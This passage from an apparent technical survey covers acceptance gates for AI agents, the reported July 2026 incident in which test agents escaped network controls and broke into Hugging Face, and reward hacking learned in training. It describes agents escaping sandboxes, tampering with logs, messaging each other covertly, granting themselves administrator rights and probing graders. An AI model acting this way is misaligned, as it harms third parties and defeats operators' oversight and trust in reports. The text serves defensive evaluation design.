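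After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged candidates. The researchers had repaired the gates using the same kinds of damage, so they didn't take this as proof of quality. They froze the gates and tried new kinds of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 candidates, or 23.3 percent. One was a data-processing agreement with every required heading and no text under any of them. The team had already fixed this fault in the gate where they first found it, but not in three similar gates.

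The raw count was 21 of 67, but the researchers removed seven candidates that met the stated requirement. For example, one loop forbids fixed delays in test code, and emptying the tests removes the delays. The corrected rate, 14 of 60 or 23.3 percent, is not a failure rate for ordinary use, since few agents submit documents stripped of their content. It does show that a score of zero means little when the same attacks were used to guide the repairs.

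This method of damaging the agent's work cannot expose faults in the software that reads the result. Two agent programs from outside the project audited the engine and found three such faults, all in checks that relied on an answer from the thing being checked. In one case, the record of which gate had run came from the gate itself.

### Adding a judge and enforcing a limit

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove a result about PROCTOR's kind of rule, where a change needs approval from both a mechanical check and a model judge. The mechanical check alone would have accepted everything the combined gate accepts. Adding the judge, however bad it is, can therefore raise only the false rejection rate, not the false acceptance rate. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad's evidence rule likewise keeps a judge from overruling stronger evidence.

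The result holds for a fixed set of candidates, but if an agent keeps trying until something passes, adding a judge can still increase the share of accepted work that is wrong. In the earlier example, a gate received 10,000 attempts and accepted 190 correct candidates and 98 wrong ones, so 34 percent of the accepted work was wrong. Suppose a judge then approves half of those correct candidates and 90 percent of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more confident. The combined gate accepts 95 correct candidates and about 88 wrong ones. The false acceptance rate falls from 1 to 0.9 percent, but 48 percent of the accepted work is wrong. A judge is worth adding only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong candidates than of the correct ones.

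The team also found that their own time limits did not work as stated. Every loop had a stated maximum running time, but the engine checked the clock only between attempts, so a loop limited to 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300. Because nothing enforced the limits, nobody had noticed that most were unrealistic. Sixty-five of the 69 loops allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while a real agent's median attempt took 48 seconds.

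Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked covers this case. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose checking it by deleting the code that enforces a limit and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, the limit is only nominal. When they removed the enforcement code from the repaired engine, a run with a two-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds and the test failed.

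## Incidents and influence that crosses the boundary

Most of the faults in the previous section were in the gates themselves. Influence can also cross the boundary when the gate is sound, through the systems around it or through training. It can even arise without contact between the two sides, if the same kind of model writes both the work and the check.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got past the controls on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer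 worked, not to steal answers.

OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's interpretation is well supported, because the agents had already worked out how the benchmark generated its expected answers and had little need to steal them. METR also examined the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, although it left much of that work to AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

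### A hidden grader is worth finding

The agents did not simply submit the answers, because they believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this check. The agents' uncertainty about the check prevented some easy false passes, but it also gave hundreds of them a reason to look for information about the scorer, even inside another company.

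Publishing the grading method would have removed that reason, but this gate was so weak that the agents could then have passed by submitting the answers. A gate has to work even when its grading method is public. SplitBench aims for this by keeping only the hidden data and a random seed secret. Agents could still gain by finding those secrets, so an operator should keep them few, renew them often, and store no copy on any service the agents can reach.

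Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But an agent that cannot pass a task honestly and does not give up can only work on the grader. Letting agents report broken tasks, which reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, might have given some of these agents another option.

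### What a list of permitted destinations leaves open

The agents reached the internet through a package service, which supplies software libraries and which OpenAI allowed them to use. In July, they exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. In May, other agents had used it to leave notes for one another with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Patching flaws would not have prevented the notes, because the service let its users store things.

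A rule that permits a destination permits both kinds of misuse, a gap that Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge in SplitBench.

It is safer to restrict what an agent can do at a destination as well as which destinations it can reach. By default, SplitBench forwards only requests for model output to the service that runs the agent's model, because the same provider may also offer file storage, where one run could leave material for another, and web searches that bypass the proxy. An operator could also give each run its own read-only copy of the packages it needs. An agent repairing the date function needs no network access beyond its connection to the model.

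Messages between agents also undermine limits on each agent's submissions, because 1,000 agents that submit once each and share the verdicts can search like one agent with 1,000 submissions. Such limits also do not prevent agents from running experiments likely to ruin their own task in order to gather information about the scorer for the others, as METR found some of the agents in July did.

### Why every design trusts its isolation layer

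A verdict is a record that a program writes on a machine. An agent that controls the machine can replace the program, the record, and any check on either. Moving the check to a second machine helps only if the agent can't cross the boundary between them. Even a proof kernel without bugs depends on such a boundary, since an agent that can change the stored verdict can record a pass without a proof.

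Every design therefore has to rely on some boundary that it cannot check from within. Houlamy and colleagues trust containers and virtual machines to enforce their configured limits, and assume that defenders will find and patch bugs in them. If an agent escapes because SplitBench misconfigured a container, they count that as a flaw in SplitBench, but their claims don't cover escapes through bugs in the container software.

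That kind of assumption failed in July, when two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, that the recorded output of a command was false, though all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts came from a different record than those logs. The discrepancy matters for any gate whose operator audits accepted work by reading transcripts.

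An operator can also assume a boundary exists when it does not. Anthropic searched its records for security incidents involving Claude and missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. It found them in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An operator can catch some of these mistakes by trying to reach a forbidden destination from inside the sandbox before each run, instead of relying on the settings.

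### When verdicts become rewards

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's verdicts as rewards, which makes the behaviour in rewarded runs more common. The verifier's mistakes can therefore influence the next generator even if no run interferes with the verifier.

Suppose that 1 percent of a model's runs use a shortcut that always fools the gate, and that honest runs pass 20 percent of the time. In a simplified form of training, the next model copies the mix of behaviour found among the passing runs. If x is the share of runs that use the shortcut, the next model's share is

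x / (x + 0.2(1 − x))

The share rises from 1 percent to 5 percent after one round, 20 percent after two, 56 percent after three and 86 percent after four. Real training also improves honest work, which slows the rise. On an impossible task, however, every pass comes from a shortcut, so one round removes all honest behaviour.

Training against a gate also passes far more information about it to the model than other uses of the gate do. A developer who runs eight finished models against a gate and keeps the best one learns at most 3 bits from that choice. A training run with 100,000 pass-or-fail rewards can carry up to 100,000 bits about the gate into the model.

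OpenAI reviewed the training behind the July incident and found that agents had been rewarded for taking shortcuts. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, the agent could not complete the task with the tools supplied, so it gave itself administrator rights, finished the task and was rewarded. Such probing of infrastructure became more common over one training run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but serious cases of it rose sharply.

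Selection by a flawed gate would produce this behaviour, but OpenAI had no comparison run with sound graders, so other causes remain possible. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Fixing the environments before training is difficult. *Avalon-M1* reports that its environments were audited before training, yet 305 fixes were still merged across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another set included problems whose statements were empty. A fix stops further rewards for a shortcut, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from earlier rewards.

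A model may also learn something more general than a particular shortcut. Researchers at OpenAI call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. They report that training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A model with this habit could apply it to a gate that was not part of its training.

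### How far learned cheating spreads

An Anthropic experiment in 2025 suggested that the damage could spread well beyond grading. As Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that had learned to exploit flaws in their coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, including by committing sabotage.

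Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a narrower result in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst environments they could find, many of them broken or exploitable, and then tested it in three kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| Tasks with a grader, including a replica of the conditions before the Hugging Face attack | Hacked, cheated and exploited the grading |
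| Ordinary safety tests, such as a request for help with a terrorist plot or an invitation to escape | Refused, and did no worse than the regular model |
| The same safety tests, with a notice that the model would be graded and a grader in plain view | Sometimes did what it had otherwise refused to do |

The effects of the training thus spread from some graded tasks to others, but the model's behaviour elsewhere changed only when someone presented the situation as a graded task. The model may have learned to treat cheating as part of being graded, so the habit did not affect how it behaved in general. The experiment doesn't establish this, and a model might also behave well in ordinary safety tests because it recognises them.

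The result is mildly reassuring for ordinary users but not for anyone running an acceptance gate, because an agent trying to pass a gate is doing a graded task. If its instructions describe the tests and its workspace contains a test command, it is working in conditions similar to those in which the trained model behaved worst.

The damage can also spread beyond graded tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. The researchers first trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and exploitable grading. They used a patched version of the same environment as a control. They conclude that the documents did not protect the models from broader misbehaviour. The patched control separates the effect of the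 flaws from the effect of training on programming problems. OpenAI's review lacked such a control.

A developer can at least keep the acceptance gate out of training by using one set of verifiers for rewards and another, with different code and tests, for acceptance. If a new model's pass rate rises on the first set but not on the second, the model has probably learned the quirks of the reward verifiers. This works only while nobody trains on the second set or repeatedly picks models by their scores on it.

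### Mistakes that the generator and verifier share

Suppose one model writes the date function and another, perfectly isolated from it, writes the tests. Each omits the rule about century years 20 percent of the time. If the omissions are independent, both occur in 4 percent of cases, and the gate accepts a wrong function. If the models come from the same family and a gap in their shared training causes both omissions, they could occur together in as many as 20 percent of cases. At that maximum, the gate would accept every function with this error, rather than 20 percent of them, although no information had crossed the boundary.

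In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) warn that if agents write benchmarks for other agents that share their biases, the tasks may drift towards the narrow set of problems that both already know. They recommend using different models, training data and tools, but do not measure how much this helps.

The available measurements are indirect. Iyengar found that LLM judges often accept the same wrong answers, but this measures agreement among verifiers rather than between a verifier and the generator. In Yin and colleagues' study, a model that wrote a verifier for a banking task left the same permitted step out of both the verifier and its own trial solution, which caused the verifier to reject valid solutions. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, to search the transcripts for tampering, and the model missed some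 cases. METR mostly attributes this to the complexity of the tampering. Without a second model for comparison, nobody can tell whether a shared blind spot contributed.

A direct test of shared error would have one model produce candidates while two equally capable models, one from the same family and one from another, write the verifiers. If the same-family verifier accepted more wrong candidates, and the result held with the roles reversed, the difference would measure the shared error. Until someone runs such a test, the safest course is to take some of the evidence from a source that no model wrote, such as a trusted calendar.

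### Patching against growing pressure

OpenAI had repaired the package service once before the attack. It took the compromised service offline on 5 July, blocked the flaw the agents had used, removed their shared credentials and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and another flaw that let them reach the internet.

On a pessimistic view, this is what normally happens. The argument, like the Qwen team's, starts from the gap between what a verifier checks and what people want, which models learn to exploit during training. Each patch makes one exploit harder to reach, but longer tasks and more tools create new ones, and growing computing power lets the search cover more of them, so people writing patches by hand eventually can't keep up.

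Training the verifier alongside the generator helps, but the generator can get unlimited verdicts from the verifier, while the verifier needs people to settle the hard cases. MIRI reports that, according to several sources, a given exploit now takes more steps and more complex ones, which provides some support for this argument.

The argument describes what happens under unlimited pressure, and doesn't show how close current systems are to that point. In the July incident, almost any reviewer, human or model, would have recognised that breaking into another company was wrong, but that judgement wasn't applied in time. Separation is also more than a patch, because if the expected answers never enter the agent's environment, the agent can't find them by searching it, however much computing power it has. The argument applies more strongly to the isolation layer, which is large, complex software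 that people keep having to patch.

OpenAI's answer is to use several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. If each of three independent controls stops 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if 1,200 agents make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 percent, and if that agent can send messages, it can show the others how. Independence is also hard to achieve. In July, a single package service provided a way around both the separation between agents and the block on internet access.

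The layers therefore also have to include detection and a prompt response. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is a judgement made in hindsight about a known attack.

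Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that tests of hacking skill are especially exposed to cheating because cheating uses the same skill the test measures, whereas in most tests it is a distraction from that skill. An agent asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-examined cryptographic library may find it easier to break out of an ordinary container and read the answer. The test environment therefore has to be more secure than the target.

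They distinguish inner protections, which rely on the agent's own good behaviour, from outer ones, such as hardware-enforced isolation and separate access rights for the agent and the answers. They think these tests should not rely on inner protections. Inner protections can still reduce the number of attacks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

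Because any outer protection might fail, Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend planting random values where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's work, the evaluator discards the score. Unlike Wahi's impossible test case, such a value also shows which part of the environment the agent reached.

They suggest a spending limit as a rough measure of security. An evaluator might spend $10,000 on deliberate attacks and treat the environment as secure enough if none succeeds, provided that solving the tasks honestly costs less than that. The comparison assumes that each agent works alone. Agents that share their discoveries can spread the work of an attack over hundreds of runs, so the evaluator would have to base the limit on the combined budget of all agents that might communicate.
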